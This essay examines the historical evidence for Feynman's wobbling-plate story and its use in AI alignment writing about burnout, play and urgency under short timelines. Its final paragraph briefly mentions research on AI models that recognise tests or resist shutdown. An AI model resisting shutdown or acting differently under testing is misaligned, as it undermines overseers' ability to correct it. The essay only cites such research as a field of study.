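# Feynman's Wobbling Plate and the Case for Curiosity over Urgency in AI Alignment Research

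## Feynman's account of the plate and what the record supports

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. Some alignment researchers have short timelines, meaning they expect AI to match or exceed people at most intellectual work within a few years. They worry about burnout, a lasting exhaustion and loss of interest in work that a person used to be able to do. Several writers in the field cite the physicist Richard Feynman's story of his own burnout after the Second World War. He said that he recovered by working on an unimportant problem, the wobble of a plate that somebody threw in a cafeteria, and that the work that followed won him a Nobel Prize.

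Feynman shared the 1965 Nobel Prize in Physics with Julian Schwinger and Sin-itiro Tomonaga for their work on quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and electrically charged particles interact.

### The story as Feynman told it

Feynman and Leighton (1985) tell the story of the plate in *The Dignified Professor*, a chapter of the memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* The chapter opens with a defence of teaching. In the 1940s Feynman had watched the members of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, a research centre where nobody had classes to teach, and he pitied them. When they had no ideas, they had no other work to show. They felt guilty, and still no ideas came, because neither students nor experimenters were bringing them problems.

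Feynman's own trouble began when he moved to Cornell University from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the atomic bomb. People at Los Alamos had worked as fast as they could and finished everything at the last minute, and Feynman kept the habit. He sketched his first lecture course on the night train, rushed into the physics department the next morning to ask whether he had missed his class, and learned that classes started in eight days. His wife, Arline, had died of tuberculosis while he was at Los Alamos.

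Feynman taught good courses but could not start any research. He read the *Arabian Nights* in the library. He remembered writing a sentence or two about a problem in gamma rays and getting no further, and he decided that the war and his wife's death had burned him out. Looking back, he added that he had not known how much work it takes to prepare good lectures for the first time, so he had thought he was idle when he was working full time.

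Offers from other employers made him feel worse, since each came from people who expected something of him. Then Princeton University and the Institute offered him a post designed to suit him, with his time split equally between them so that he could keep teaching. The offer was so out of proportion that he laughed at it while shaving. He reasoned that nobody could live up to such an opinion, so he had no duty to try, and that he had no duty to live up to anyone else's opinion either, including Cornell's. As he told it, Robert Wilson, who headed Cornell's nuclear laboratory, called him in that same day and told him that he was teaching well, that anything more was luck, and that a university takes the risk when it hires a professor. Feynman said this "released me from the feeling of guilt."

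He decided to play only after that. At school he had worked out why a stream of water narrows as it falls from a tap, even though somebody else had already done it, and he resolved to treat physics that way again. Within a week, a man in the cafeteria threw a plate in the air. Feynman noticed the plate wobbling and its red Cornell medallion going round, and he set out to find how the two rates were related. He took the answer to Hans Bethe, the senior theorist who had brought him to Cornell. Bethe found it interesting but asked what its importance was. Feynman said it had none whatsoever and that he was doing it for fun. He went on from wobbles to the way electron orbits move in relativity, then to the Dirac equation (the relativistic equation for the electron), and then to quantum electrodynamics and what he called his "thesis-type problems", which he had dropped for the war. The work felt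 effortless to him. He concluded that the diagrams and everything else he won the Nobel Prize for "came from that piddling around with the wobbling plate."

In this account, Feynman's guilt lifted before anyone threw the plate, because he had changed his mind about what he owed other people. He had a salary at the time and was doing his teaching job well. The plate was the first thing he worked on afterward.

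### Two wobbles to every turn

Gravity pulls on every part of a flying plate alike, so it cannot twist the plate about its centre. If we ignore the air, the plate's angular momentum **L** therefore stays constant in size and direction until it lands. The plate's axis, the line through its centre perpendicular to its face, usually points slightly away from **L**. The wobble is the motion of this axis as it sweeps round **L** in a narrow cone.

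Its speed depends on the plate's moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to set a body turning about a given line and which grows with the square of the distance between the mass and that line. Let I₃ be the moment about the plate's own axis and I₁ the moment about a diameter. If **n** is the direction of the axis and θ its tilt away from **L**, the plate's whole rotation is

**ω** = **L**/I₁ + L cos θ (1/I₃ − 1/I₁) **n**

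The second term turns the plate about its own axis, so only the first term moves that axis, carrying it around **L** at the wobble rate, L/I₁. The spin rate, at which the medallion goes around, is the component of **ω** along the axis, L cos θ/I₃.

A thin disc's moment of inertia about its axis, I₃, is twice its moment of inertia about a diameter, I₁. If x and y are a particle's positions along two perpendicular diameters, its squared distance from the axis is x² + y², while its squared distance from either diameter is just one of those squares. Because the plate is round, x² and y² have equal totals over all its particles. The ratio of wobble rate to spin rate is then 2/cos θ, where θ is the tilt. At small tilt the ratio is about 2, so a plate that turns three times a second wobbles about six times. The ratio is 2.03 at 10 degrees and 2.31 at 30 degrees, which is why Feynman specified a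 slight angle.

Feynman remembered the ratio backwards, saying that the medallion turned twice as fast as the plate wobbled, when in fact the wobble is twice as fast as the spin. *Feynman's Dining Hall Dynamics* (Chao, 1989), a letter to *Physics Today* by Benjamin Fong Chao of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, corrected him. In a frame that turns with the plate, the wobble rate is the spin rate times (I₃ − I₁)/I₁, and for a thin disc that factor is 1. Returning to the cafeteria's frame adds one more spin rate, so the wobble rate is twice the spin rate. The same calculation gives no wobble for a slender rod, and a wobble slightly faster than once a day for the slightly flattened Earth. Chao could not tell whether Feynman had made a mistake or had set a practical joke for people who do physics without experimenting. He pointed out that the story appears halfway through the text, on page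 157 of 314.

Feynman's error goes beyond one number. He also said that he saw the medallion going round faster than the wobble, but a plate thrown at a slight tilt wobbles faster than it spins. He may have misjudged it in the cafeteria, but he remembered balancing the accelerations and showing them to Bethe, so he more likely had it right in the 1940s and reversed it in memory over the next four decades. This does not make the episode doubtful, since working problems out from the forces was his habit. Theodore Welton, who studied with him at MIT, described in a memoir printed by Physics Today (2007) how the young Feynman stubbornly refused Lagrange's compact methods and insisted on identifying every force. But Feynman told a backwards detail vividly and with full confidence, which affects how far the rest of his account can be trusted.

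### Dates, letters and the Nobel lecture

Feynman also got some dates wrong. In a list of facts in *Surely You're Joking*, he put both Arline's death and his move to Cornell in 1946. She died in the summer of 1945, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *The Magician*, and he reached Cornell that autumn. He said the slump felt like a few years but could not have been that long, and about a year and a half passed between his arrival and the spring of 1947.

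James Gleick's biography *Genius* (1992) is the best check on the story. Gleick never met Feynman but, as The New York Review of Books' *Richard P. Feynman* recounts, interviewed more than a hundred people and read Feynman's unpublished letters. Feynman did go through a slump, which both Bethe and Philip Morrison, who shared Feynman's office, noticed. For a while Feynman got up at 8:30 every morning and tried to force himself to work.

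Gleick also describes events that the chapter leaves out. Feynman's father died of a stroke in October 1946. Nine days later Feynman wrote a love letter to his dead wife and put it in a box, and nobody read it again until after his own death. Grief explains the slump at least as well as overwork or lack of play, and if grief caused it, he may have recovered partly because time passed. He also still had some ideas during this period. At the end of 1945 he was writing to a colleague about a nuclear-powered jet that would circle the Earth inside the atmosphere, flying upside down to avoid leaving it too early, until it was fast enough to set off for another planet.

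A letter from early 1947 is harder to reconcile with the memoir. *Feynman 1947 letter on path integral for the Dirac equation* (2024) describes thirteen handwritten pages that Feynman sent to Welton four months before the June conference on quantum theory at Shelter Island. He was trying to extend to the electron the method of his doctoral thesis, which calculates a particle's behaviour by adding up contributions from every path it could take. He told Welton that he was "struggling with the Dirac Equ." and wanted to understand the ideas of all branches of theoretical physics but, as Gleick remarks, he said nothing about having fun.

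Counting back four months from June puts Feynman's work on the Dirac equation in February. Gleick dates the Institute's offer to the spring, after J. Robert Oppenheimer had become its director-designate, and places the talk with Wilson and the plate within days of Feynman laughing off the offer. The published dates do not settle whether the memoir's order (plate, electron orbits, Dirac) is right. If spring means March or later, Feynman was already well into the Dirac work before he saw the plate, and the order is wrong. If the offer came in the first weeks of the year, the order is just possible.

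Gleick suggests that the influence may have run the other way, with Feynman's work on his theory leading him to notice the plate. Spin was one of the biggest obstacles to the theory because the method of his thesis could not handle it, so his eye "might have been drawn to things that spun". This is a guess, though a reasonable one. If it is right, the plate was part of his work on the problem rather than a break from it.

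The historian Adrian Wüthrich's *Feynman's Struggle and Dyson's Surprise* lends the memoir some support. Using manuscript pages from the Caltech archives, Wüthrich traces the famous diagrams, line sketches that each stand for one term of a calculation, back to Feynman's search for an interpretation of the Dirac equation. So if the plate did lead him back to that equation, there is a link from the plate to the diagrams. But the attempt in his letter to Welton worked only in a simplified model with one dimension of space. Feynman never got it to work in three, and he soon took up a very different method.

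Feynman's Nobel lecture, *The Development of the Space-Time View of Quantum Electrodynamics* (1965), is the account he gave closest to the events, and it doesn't mention the plate. He set out to tell how the ideas had really come to him, including the blind alleys, and warned that he would include anecdotes of no scientific value. He described a beer party in Princeton where a visiting physicist told him of the paper he needed, and a telephone call in which his supervisor, John Wheeler, announced that all electrons are the same electron. The omission of the plate is weak evidence, since the lecture also leaves out Arline's death and his burnout. Still, the plate story would have fit a lecture that traced the origins of the work and had room for anecdotes.

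### Shelter Island and the Lamb shift

Instead of the plate, the lecture describes about eight years of work on one problem. As an undergraduate, Feynman had read that quantum electrodynamics gave infinite answers, partly because an electron acts on itself with infinite energy. He worked on this problem before the war, and during the war he carried scraps of paper on buses to keep working on it. He found that in his own version of the theory, the probabilities of all possible outcomes did not add up to 100%. A few years after the war, he knew many ways of writing the theory down and was, in his words, "unsuccessfully struggling" with that fault.

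In April 1947 Willis Lamb, at Columbia University, sent microwaves through hot hydrogen and found a gap of about 1,000 megacycles between two energy levels that should have been equal according to Dirac's theory. He reported it at Shelter Island, in a meeting that Feynman and Bethe both attended. Bethe worked out a rough explanation on a train and telephoned Feynman with the result, which Feynman did not remember fully appreciating at the time.

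Back at Cornell, Bethe lectured on his calculation of the Lamb shift. He said that any change to the theory that removed the infinities at high frequencies would do, even a physically wrong one, and that if it also respected relativity, the remaining confusion would go away. Feynman told him after the lecture that he could have such a change by the next day. Their first attempt at the blackboard made the infinity much worse, so Feynman taught himself to calculate an electron's action on itself, which he had never done before. With his modification, the answer was finite. He described his diagrams as part of his effort to make such calculations quicker.

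Others who were there, or who later studied the papers, give the same weight to experiment. Schweber (1986), in *Feynman and the visualization of space-time processes*, called Shelter Island the stimulus for many of the important postwar advances in the field. Schwinger, in *A Path to Quantum Electrodynamics* (1989), wrote that Lamb's measurement and Bethe's calculation showed the need for a working relativistic theory. Welton met Feynman at conferences after the war and found him full of ideas, but thought his mind was not where it belonged. In the months after Shelter Island, while everybody else was racing to calculate Lamb's gap, Welton kept wondering where Feynman was. Feynman explained in January 1948, telling Welton that Bethe had finally pointed him in the right direction.

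Even without the plate, Lamb would have measured the gap and Bethe would have given his lecture in Ithaca. It is hard to see what other than the measurement would have moved Feynman past his difficulty with the probabilities. The memoir has some support, because a man who could not get past two sentences on gamma rays would hardly have promised Bethe a solution overnight. Something had therefore restored Feynman's ability to work by the summer of 1947. The plate, or rather the permission that came before it, may well have been part of that, but it was far from being the source of the diagrams.

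The lecture contains a different, perhaps better, argument for curiosity. Feynman had spent years rewriting electrodynamics in different forms without using any of them to solve a relativistic problem. When Bethe needed a modification of the theory, Feynman knew, as he put it, "every way to modify quantum electrodynamics known to man". He had learned these methods without asking what they were for, but he had done so while trying to get rid of the infinities, a problem that everyone in the field thought important. He also said that most of the ideas he developed along the way played no part in the final result.

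### Fast work at Los Alamos

Feynman also spent a long stretch on urgent work that went well. At Los Alamos he led a small group of theorists, including Welton, who recalled that they worked "unmercifully" and that their morale was as high as any. When Edward Teller proposed building the bomb from a compound of the explosive metal with hydrogen, which would need less of the metal, Bethe asked the group for a verdict. As part of their answer, they put together and checked a formula for the critical mass in one very hard day. They rejected the proposal because the hydrogen slowed the chain reaction so much that the efficiency would be practically zero. Welton called this perhaps the most stimulating time of his adult life, and was sure that it had sharpened Feynman for what came later.

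Somebody had already stated these problems, and the group could test each new method against a special case with a known answer. Feynman also found time to pick locks and repair calculating machines, until Bethe forbade the repairs as a waste of a theorist's time. In *Interview of Richard Feynman* (Weiner, 1966), he recalled walks in the canyons after supper. The Los Alamos style of work also had some influence on the physics that won the prize. Gleick describes Bethe's calculation on the train as a blunt estimate in the wartime style, which ignored relativity and cut the infinities off.

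The wartime work may have left Feynman worse off. Schwinger met him at Los Alamos about a week after the first bomb test and found him glum, lamenting the time he had lost for physics. Gleick thinks that three years of driven, purposeful work left a void that Feynman could not easily fill. But the end of the project, Arline's death and the move to a new job all happened within about half a year, and his case alone is not enough to separate their effects.

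### One success, told afterwards

Feynman was the person best placed to say that he felt guilty, that Wilson's remark helped, and that physics became enjoyable again. He was less well placed to judge whether the plate *caused* his later work, because that depends on what would have happened without it, and he made the judgement nearly forty years later, knowing how things had turned out. He was also a practised storyteller. Gleick writes that his friends admired his stories and watched him polish and retell them. His Caltech colleague Murray Gell-Mann complained of the "huge amount of energy" Feynman spent generating anecdotes about himself (quoted in Physics Today's *Feynman the joker*, 2018).

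Even if Feynman's account is accurate in every word, it is the kind of story that gets told because the teller became successful. Publishers rarely seek memoirs from physicists who enjoyed working on a small problem and never did anything else of note. The physicist Chad Orzel, in *Advent Calendar of Science Stories 11*, retells the plate story as a lesson in how to stay interested over a long career, and concedes that not every playful investigation will lead to a Nobel Prize. To learn how often play leads to important work, one would also have to count the playful investigations that didn't, along with the people who solved the main problem by never ceasing to work on it.

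Schwinger reached quantum electrodynamics by a different route and shared the Nobel Prize with Feynman, and Gleick writes that he never seemed to lose a stride. Welton, by contrast, had a promising formula for the energy shift before Shelter Island but held it back to perfect it. He returned from his holiday to find that Bethe had already calculated the shift, then worked desperately to catch up and never did.

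## How alignment writers use the story against guilt and urgency

Alignment writers rarely mention the plate itself. Two explicit uses are known, though there may be others. *Spinning Plates*, a page of advice about motivation, retells the story, and a reader mentioned the story in a comment on an essay by the alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Other writers argue similarly against guilt and urgency without mentioning the plate, and some of what they describe is closer to Feynman's own account than the retelling in *Spinning Plates* is.

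### Interest as a source of information

*Spinning Plates* seems to come from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that ran workshops on thinking and making decisions. The text refers readers to "the CFAR toolkit" and recommends several CFAR exercises. However, the origin is unconfirmed, because no chapter of that name appears in the workshops' reference book, *Participant Handbook* (Sabien, 2021), or in the edition of CFAR's handbook on the web forum LessWrong. CFAR grew out of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, and in 2016 CFAR announced that it would focus on helping people think about those risks.

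In this version of the story, Feynman got over his slump by turning to whatever interested him. The explanation relies on a common distinction in psychology between System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. System 1 tracks far more than a person is aware of. When somebody feels drawn to a subject, it is often because System 1 has detected signs that the subject will help with one of their goals, though they may not know which goal or how. If they override the feeling by willpower, they work against their own motivation and lose the information behind the feeling.

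The advice is to ask yourself regularly what you find interesting and not to ignore it, sometimes even when you have reasoned that it is a waste of time. System 1 can be wrong, so CFAR offers exercises for testing an interest that seems to conflict with your goals. If the interest survives, following it will prove fruitful "more often than not". The only supporting example is Feynman's.

His case would fit this mechanism best if Gleick guessed correctly that Feynman noticed the plate because he was stuck on the problem of spin. His interest would then have contained information that he could not have put into words. But that information would have come from years of work on quantum electrodynamics. Anybody else in the cafeteria could have found the plate just as fascinating without it leading anywhere.

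CFAR's handbook chapter *Taste & Shaping* is more careful about trusting taste. It describes a mathematics professor who has seen hundreds or thousands of attempted proofs and can often tell at a glance whether a student is on a promising path, without being able to say why. Before trusting such taste, the chapter advises, people should ask whether the cases that trained it were varied enough and whether they resemble the current problem. People who rely on their taste too early can train themselves out of good lines of inquiry and never know what they missed. CFAR rates its general framework as having strong anecdotal support but no formal research.

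The professor's kind of taste is hard to acquire in alignment because nobody has yet had to align a system far more capable than people, so there are no past attempts to learn from. A researcher's curiosity may still be a good guide to what is strange about today's models, or to which piece of mathematics is worth a week, but it is a weaker guide to what will matter later.

CFAR also taught people to ask almost the opposite question. Sabien opens the handbook with the mathematician Richard Hamming, who was notorious at Bell Laboratories for asking colleagues what the most important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them.

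### Urgent thinking and playful thinking

Benson-Tilsen's essay *Please Don't Throw Your Mind Away* (LessWrong, February 2023) is mostly a dialogue with a newcomer who plans to study machine learning because powerful AI may be close. The newcomer gets excited only when describing a video of an octopus swirling strangely, perhaps to scare off predators by looking like an army. Benson-Tilsen is worried because machine learning has pushed aside the newcomer's real interest, animal behaviour.

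The essay distinguishes three kinds of thinking:

- *Urgent fake thinking* takes in little information and doesn't notice contradictions. An example is rehearsing the arguments from a blog post in reply to rehearsed questions.
- *Urgent real thinking* starts from how somebody wants the world to go and works out how to get there, including any science they would have to do on the way.
- *Playful thinking* needs no justification of that sort. Children do it all the time, and the newcomer was doing it with the octopus.

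Benson-Tilsen's examples are similar to Feynman's plate. They include why water on a wall sometimes leaves a wet patch shaped like an A and sometimes like a V, and how the hollow body of a guitar can make a string louder without adding energy.

Urgency crowds out play partly through social pressure. Established researchers tell newcomers to keep up their other interests, but get excited only when a newcomer describes a plan for preventing disaster. Newcomers who arrive ready to defer to them quickly notice this. Even without that pressure, Benson-Tilsen treated any burst of energy as a cue to sit down and think hard about alignment. Benson-Tilsen thinks repeated interruptions make a mind give up on play, much as a toddler stops stacking blocks if somebody knocks them over every time.

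One reader replied that the habit can form without social pressure if a person cares a great deal about a goal. That person then asks whether each new idea is useful. Most ideas fail this test, and the person trims the few that pass to fit the goal until they feel like obligations. Another reader explained that this does damage because even very good research ideas look unpromising at first, and somebody who cannot bear to spend a day without having an impact will drop them before they improve.

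Benson-Tilsen gives many reasons why play builds understanding. One is that ideas learned through play come to mind in more situations than ideas learned from textbook exercises. For example, Benson-Tilsen likes to stare at a mathematical object until it looks unfamiliar, then alter it or ask why it has to be the way it is. Another reason is that play leaves a person with open questions that later ideas can attach to. Here the essay mentions Feynman, but for his habit of keeping a dozen unsolved problems in mind rather than for the plate. The reader who brought up the plate was responding to this passage, and wrote one sentence about how it had got Feynman out of a "depressive funk".

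The remaining reasons are about research as a whole. A field without settled methods needs people who can find good problems, and those who only study what others recommend get little practice at that. People who follow their own interests also tend to think about things nobody else is thinking about. This last point seems the most persuasive for alignment, where many newcomers read the same posts and take the same advice. It holds even if a particular person's play leads nowhere, so it gives individuals little reason to expect their own play to succeed.

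The newcomer objects that anyone who followed this advice would "just goof off a lot". Benson-Tilsen answers that people should still dive into a subject and go fast, but should not stop themselves from doodling because the next page of the textbook is so urgent. In the comments, Benson-Tilsen wrote that it seemed sane to turn down a two-year surfing holiday because alignment is urgent, but not to stop thinking about something fascinating because it doesn't help alignment. Play can also be serious and include harsh feedback from a mentor. These replies address the charge of idleness, but not how many hours play should get. On that question, Benson-Tilsen argues in the essay that many people work far below their capacity, so an activity that draws more effort out of them need not take time from alignment. That may well be true, but it doesn't much help someone who is already tired and has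 one free evening.

One reader thought the essay used the word "fun" oddly. This reader remembered riding bicycles as a child without ever wondering how the gears worked, and polishing balls of mud without asking what made them shine. The essay's sort of fun came later, in the teenage years, from Feynman's books among others, as the thing that smart people do. A second reader agreed, and found it convenient that all the fun in the essay was physics and mathematics. Benson-Tilsen replied that the essay was about playful thinking, not fun in general, and doubted that physics was obviously more useful for alignment than drawing or dancing. The second reader then offered two lines of thought with no apparent use, about why artists leave so much out of a beautiful face and why Beatles love songs have sinister undertones. Another reader explained how both could bear on alignment, since both are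 about what people value.

The objection is good, and it also applies to Feynman. The wobbling plate was a mechanics problem, which he solved as a professional physicist and showed to the senior theorist down the hall. His story is much better evidence for playing within one's own field than for playing in general.

Another commenter was curious about useful topics and not about useless ones, and preferred it that way. Benson-Tilsen did not object to such people, and accepted that some of them do good urgent thinking and that for a lucky few, a practical reason starts work that becomes real fun. Benson-Tilsen even hoped the essay would protect them from pressure to ease off. That pressure may come from colleagues who feel pushed to copy their intensity and cannot say why doing so is harming them. If those colleagues could openly defend their own play, they could leave the intense people alone.

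### Playing for a purpose

Near the end of the dialogue, the newcomer promises to have more fun with mathematics to learn it more deeply, because that seems useful. Benson-Tilsen is dismayed. If you play to reduce the risk from AI, you are still judging each step by its use, which is the habit that play was supposed to interrupt. The practical benefits are meant to lead people who think only in terms of risk towards a different state of mind, where they are supposed to stop using those benefits as a guide.

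This is awkward for an essay that lists many justifications for having fun, and more awkward for *Spinning Plates*, which recommends idle curiosity partly because it led to a Nobel Prize. The difficulty is also practical. One reader had lost a childhood curiosity about ants and relativity after coming to feel that all learning needed a goal, and found that trying to force playful thinking made things worse.

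*Stomp out guilt and purpose of blog* (2022), a post on Matt Ball's blog, compares running sprints with playing soccer. People who set out to sprint up and down a field keep finding reasons why they have done enough, and need willpower to go on. In a soccer match they run much harder because they are trying to score, and they take the exercise for granted. A person can join a soccer team for their health without thinking about their health during the match. Similarly, a researcher could decide once, for practical reasons, to keep Friday afternoons for anything interesting, and then stop asking what each Friday is for. Someone else can also take full responsibility for the purpose, as Robert Wilson roughly did for Feynman by telling him that the risk in hiring a professor was the university's.

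MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018) describes a working version of this arrangement. It closes a series on embedded agency, the problem of describing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The usual theories treat the agent as outside that world. MIRI presented the series as a set of puzzles. Its general worry was that people who build powerful systems while confused about what an agent is will be in a bad position, so it did not try to link each puzzle to a particular way that AI might fail.

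MIRI said curiosity "isn't the ultimate reason" for choosing these problems, but argued for it as a way to work on them. A researcher looking for practical impact wants something to build on quickly and is tempted to accept a doubtful premise, while a curious one investigates what is confusing and rechecks the assumptions. So MIRI used the risk from AI to choose the topic and curiosity to choose the next step. Feynman worked much like this during his years of rewriting electrodynamics, when he always had the problem of the infinities in view, and less so when he studied the wobbling plate.

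### Borrowed values and guilt

In the dialogue, Benson-Tilsen asks whether the newcomer has read Logan Strohl on burnout. Strohl had published *My Model Of EA Burnout* a few weeks earlier. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many alignment researchers come from it. Strohl thinks burnout in the movement usually comes from spending a long time serving the values people believe they should have, at the expense of the values they do have.

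Strohl uses "values" to mean whatever actually moves a person to act. Strohl's example is somebody who cares about novelty, beauty, comfort and excitement as well as the wellbeing of others. They learn that a nuclear war, a pandemic or AI might kill everybody, and become more frightened than they have ever been. They reason, correctly, that none of their values can survive the end of the world. Over a couple of years they rebuild their career, friendships and hobbies around a new list of priorities with impact at the top, and they give up designing computer games because games don't save anyone. The new list is a sensible strategy, but it doesn't motivate them. They grow exhausted, panic at the thought of work, and eventually can hardly act at all.

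According to *My Model Of EA Burnout*, recovery takes years, perhaps a decade, and Strohl was not at all confident that humanity had that long. Strohl suggests that people who think they have no time for novels or rock climbing may not have time for the burnout that skipping them could cause. Sabien uses a graph of output over time to argue that the area under the line is what counts, and that people who try only to push the line higher often crash. Sabien adds that real records are noisy, so it is often unclear whether more effort will help, and recommends trying different amounts.

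Strohl's account matches the order of events in Feynman's chapter better than *Spinning Plates* does. Feynman began to play only after deciding that he had no duty to live up to other people's opinion of him. But he was also grieving, which no theory about borrowed values explains. Others in the movement have also offered different explanations of burnout. In the comments on *My Model Of EA Burnout*, one reader blamed a mismatch between how responsible people feel for an outcome and how much power they have over it, and Strohl then added a note that the model was incomplete. Another reader pointed to a culture that gives prestige to Important Work and makes a pleasant, balanced life look odd. adamShimi (2025), in *The True Goal Fallacy*, traced part of a repeated cycle of burnout to the unexamined belief that there is one correct goal to discover. Borrowed values also don't harm everyone.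 One response imagined a person who finds that they really do care most about impact, and who has more energy once they arrange their life around it.

Nate Soares, who led MIRI for years, made the best-known case against guilt in *Replacing Guilt*, a series of essays begun in 2015. He wanted readers to stop motivating themselves with the word "should" and to act because they care about the result. Since his argument is about motives rather than topics, a researcher could accept all of it and still spend every working hour on the most urgent problem they can find.

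### Effort and judgment

The arguments so far are about what urgency does to a researcher's energy and ideas. In June 2026, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Elias Schmied argued that trying very hard is risky even for people who never burn out. The argument runs as follows:

1. People who work on the long-term future cannot be sure whether their work does good or harm.
2. They should therefore take great care to keep their judgment sound, so that they can notice and change course if they are doing harm.
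3. Trying very hard distorts judgment, because it encourages people to bend the evidence in favour of what they are already doing and leaves them less room to step back.
4. So, other things being equal, they should try less hard.

For the first step, Schmied lists ways safety work could backfire. Bad regulation could make matters worse, activists could turn people against the cause, and technical safety research could speed up AI progress. Concern about safety also contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Schmied is sceptical of several items on the list but thinks nobody can ignore all of them. The argument applies less to people working on global health, who can be more confident that they are doing good.

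Most of the disagreement will probably be about the third step. Schmied supports it partly from introspection and partly with a theory of the brain in which beliefs and desires are both expectations about the world. On this theory, wanting something badly already biases what a person perceives. If that is right, resolving to be objective may not be enough to correct the bias. Schmied calls this part speculative and leaves open whether the reasons for trying even harder might outweigh the whole argument. A commenter pointed out that checking one's own reasoning can be hard work too, and suggested that the real danger was rushing in a direction fixed in advance. Schmied was also unhappy with the framing.

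With that correction, the argument is a good case for pausing to reflect but a weaker one for curiosity. A researcher who follows an interesting result without asking where it leads may also speed up AI progress, and may enjoy the work too much to want to find out. If it is so uncertain whether one's work helps or harms, somebody has to keep asking what the research is for, and people set that question aside when they think playfully.

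### Testimony from volunteers

Many commenters on these essays recognised themselves in them. After learning about the language model GPT-3, one decided to devote the rest of their life to alignment, then spent about six months doing whatever was fun. They credited that period with most of what made them useful as a researcher, and said that two later years of working mostly out of duty had worn down their productivity and judgment. Another thought their best ideas had come when they felt unusually little guilt, and said other people seemed to agree. A reader of Strohl reported about twenty conversations over five years with effective altruists, most of them well established. None had said that burnout was not a problem, and many had lost at least a year to it.

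These people chose to comment, and an essay in praise of play mostly attracts those who miss it. Someone who thrives on urgency has little reason to comment, and someone who played for six months and produced nothing has even less. So we can't tell from the comments how common this problem is or how often play pays off. The comments do show that some committed researchers lose their curiosity under pressure and believe this hurts their work as well as their happiness, which is enough to refute the claim that more urgency always produces more research.

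These accounts are weaker evidence that relief from guilt causes good ideas. A researcher whose ideas are going well has less to feel guilty about, so good ideas may bring relief at least as often as relief brings good ideas. To tell which came first, someone would have to record researchers' moods and work daily, before anyone knew how the work would turn out.

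## The argument from short timelines and the replies to it

Even if play restores a tired researcher and leads to better ideas, they may come too late. Physics had no deadline when Feynman got stuck. He worked on the infinities for about eight years before he had a finite answer, and if he had given up, Schwinger and Tomonaga would still have reached the theory by their own routes. Alignment researchers with short timelines expect to have fewer years than that. They also fear that there will be no second attempt, because people may not be able to correct a system more capable than themselves.

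This objection is compatible with almost everything that Benson-Tilsen and others claim about the value of play. Even after a playful researcher has a good idea, somebody still has to notice what it is good for, test it, and persuade AI companies to use it. If they finish a year after a dangerous system gets loose, the idea will be too late to help.

Nobody knows how many years are left, and forecasts have changed a lot. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) described how belief in short timelines spread through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and how forecasts lengthened in the second half of the year until they were longer than before those models came out. A researcher who changed topics with each of these shifts would have finished very little. Benson-Tilsen doubts that timelines are short.

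### An invented example

Suppose a researcher has a year free and two ways to spend it. All the numbers here are invented.

- A directed project has an 80% chance of producing 1 unit of value within the year.
- An exploration has a 10% chance of producing 20 units, but only if at least six years remain before powerful AI arrives, because other people need the rest of that time to build on the result.

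The directed project is worth 0.8 units on average. If *p* is the chance that six years remain, the exploration is worth *p* × 0.1 × 20, or 2*p*, which is more than 0.8 only if *p* exceeds 40%. A researcher who puts the chance at 30% should take the directed project, even though the exploration would be worth two and a half times as much if six years were certain.

Exploring may also bring some benefits sooner. If it yields skill and motivation worth 0.3 units within the year, its value rises to 2*p* + 0.3 and the threshold falls to 25%. The claims about energy and burnout matter here, because they are claims about how large that 0.3 really is. Other changes push the threshold up:

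| Change to the example | Chance of six years above which exploration wins |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Exploration also yields 0.3 units within the year | 25% |
| Exploration has a 5% chance of success instead of 10% | 80% |
| Directed work counts double if fewer than six years remain | 57% |

The example assumes that the exploration takes only one year of the researcher's own time. If it took all six, it should be compared with six directed projects, which are worth 4.8 units together. Exploration would then lose even if everyone knew that six years remained. For it to win, the prize would have to be more than 48 units instead of 20.

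Nobody knows the real values of the 10% and the 20, and small changes to them matter as much as large changes to the forecast. So two researchers with the same timelines can reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

### Topic, motive and hours

The example is about what to work on, not why the researcher does the work or how many hours they should put in, and people in this debate often mix these three questions together. Someone who hears that time is short may conclude that they should drop an interesting topic, feel more afraid and work at weekends. The deadline is a direct reason only to change topic. It is a reason to work longer hours only if that produces more useful work before the deadline, and a reason to be afraid only if frightened people do better research.

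The urgency of a problem, a researcher's motive for working on it and the hours they work can vary independently. A researcher can enjoy working normal hours on the most urgent problem in the field, or work seventy hours a week out of dread on a question that won't matter for twenty years.

### Which emergencies justify suspending normal life

The best-known reply to the deadline argument is mainly about working hours and hobbies. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, proposed two principles to people who had put parts of their lives on hold because of AI.

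The first is that the time-scale matters. People can get more done for a while by skipping sleep, meals, exercise or leisure, or by running up debts, but this makes things harder for them later. Somebody with five hours to fix a problem may be right to stay up all night, but with a year to fix it they will probably do better by sleeping as usual.

The second is that it matters how well people know what to do. A homeowner who must pay the mortgage or lose the house knows exactly what will help, and may sensibly work long hours at a job that leaves them too dull for anything else. Salamon argued that people who don't know what will help should protect their general abilities even if the emergency is close, because those abilities are more likely to be useful than whatever they would give them up for. Los Alamos was a well-understood emergency, because somebody had already stated the problems.

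Salamon would not have been surprised if the period of highest risk came in a couple of years, or in more than thirty. She thought many people who were burning themselves out might contribute at least as much by building general abilities, even over five years. This conclusion depended less on timelines than on how little anyone knew about making AI safe. She wanted people to follow their interests and become scientists, writers or engineers, while still doing the obvious alignment experiments where anyone knew what those were.

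So her reply still applies if powerful AI is only three years away. It gets weaker as people learn what to do, and in some areas they have learned a good deal since 2022. Researchers can now study models that recognise tests or resist being shut down, which earlier models rarely did. A researcher with a clear experiment to run on such a model has less reason to spend the month on general self-improvement than a newcomer had in 2022.

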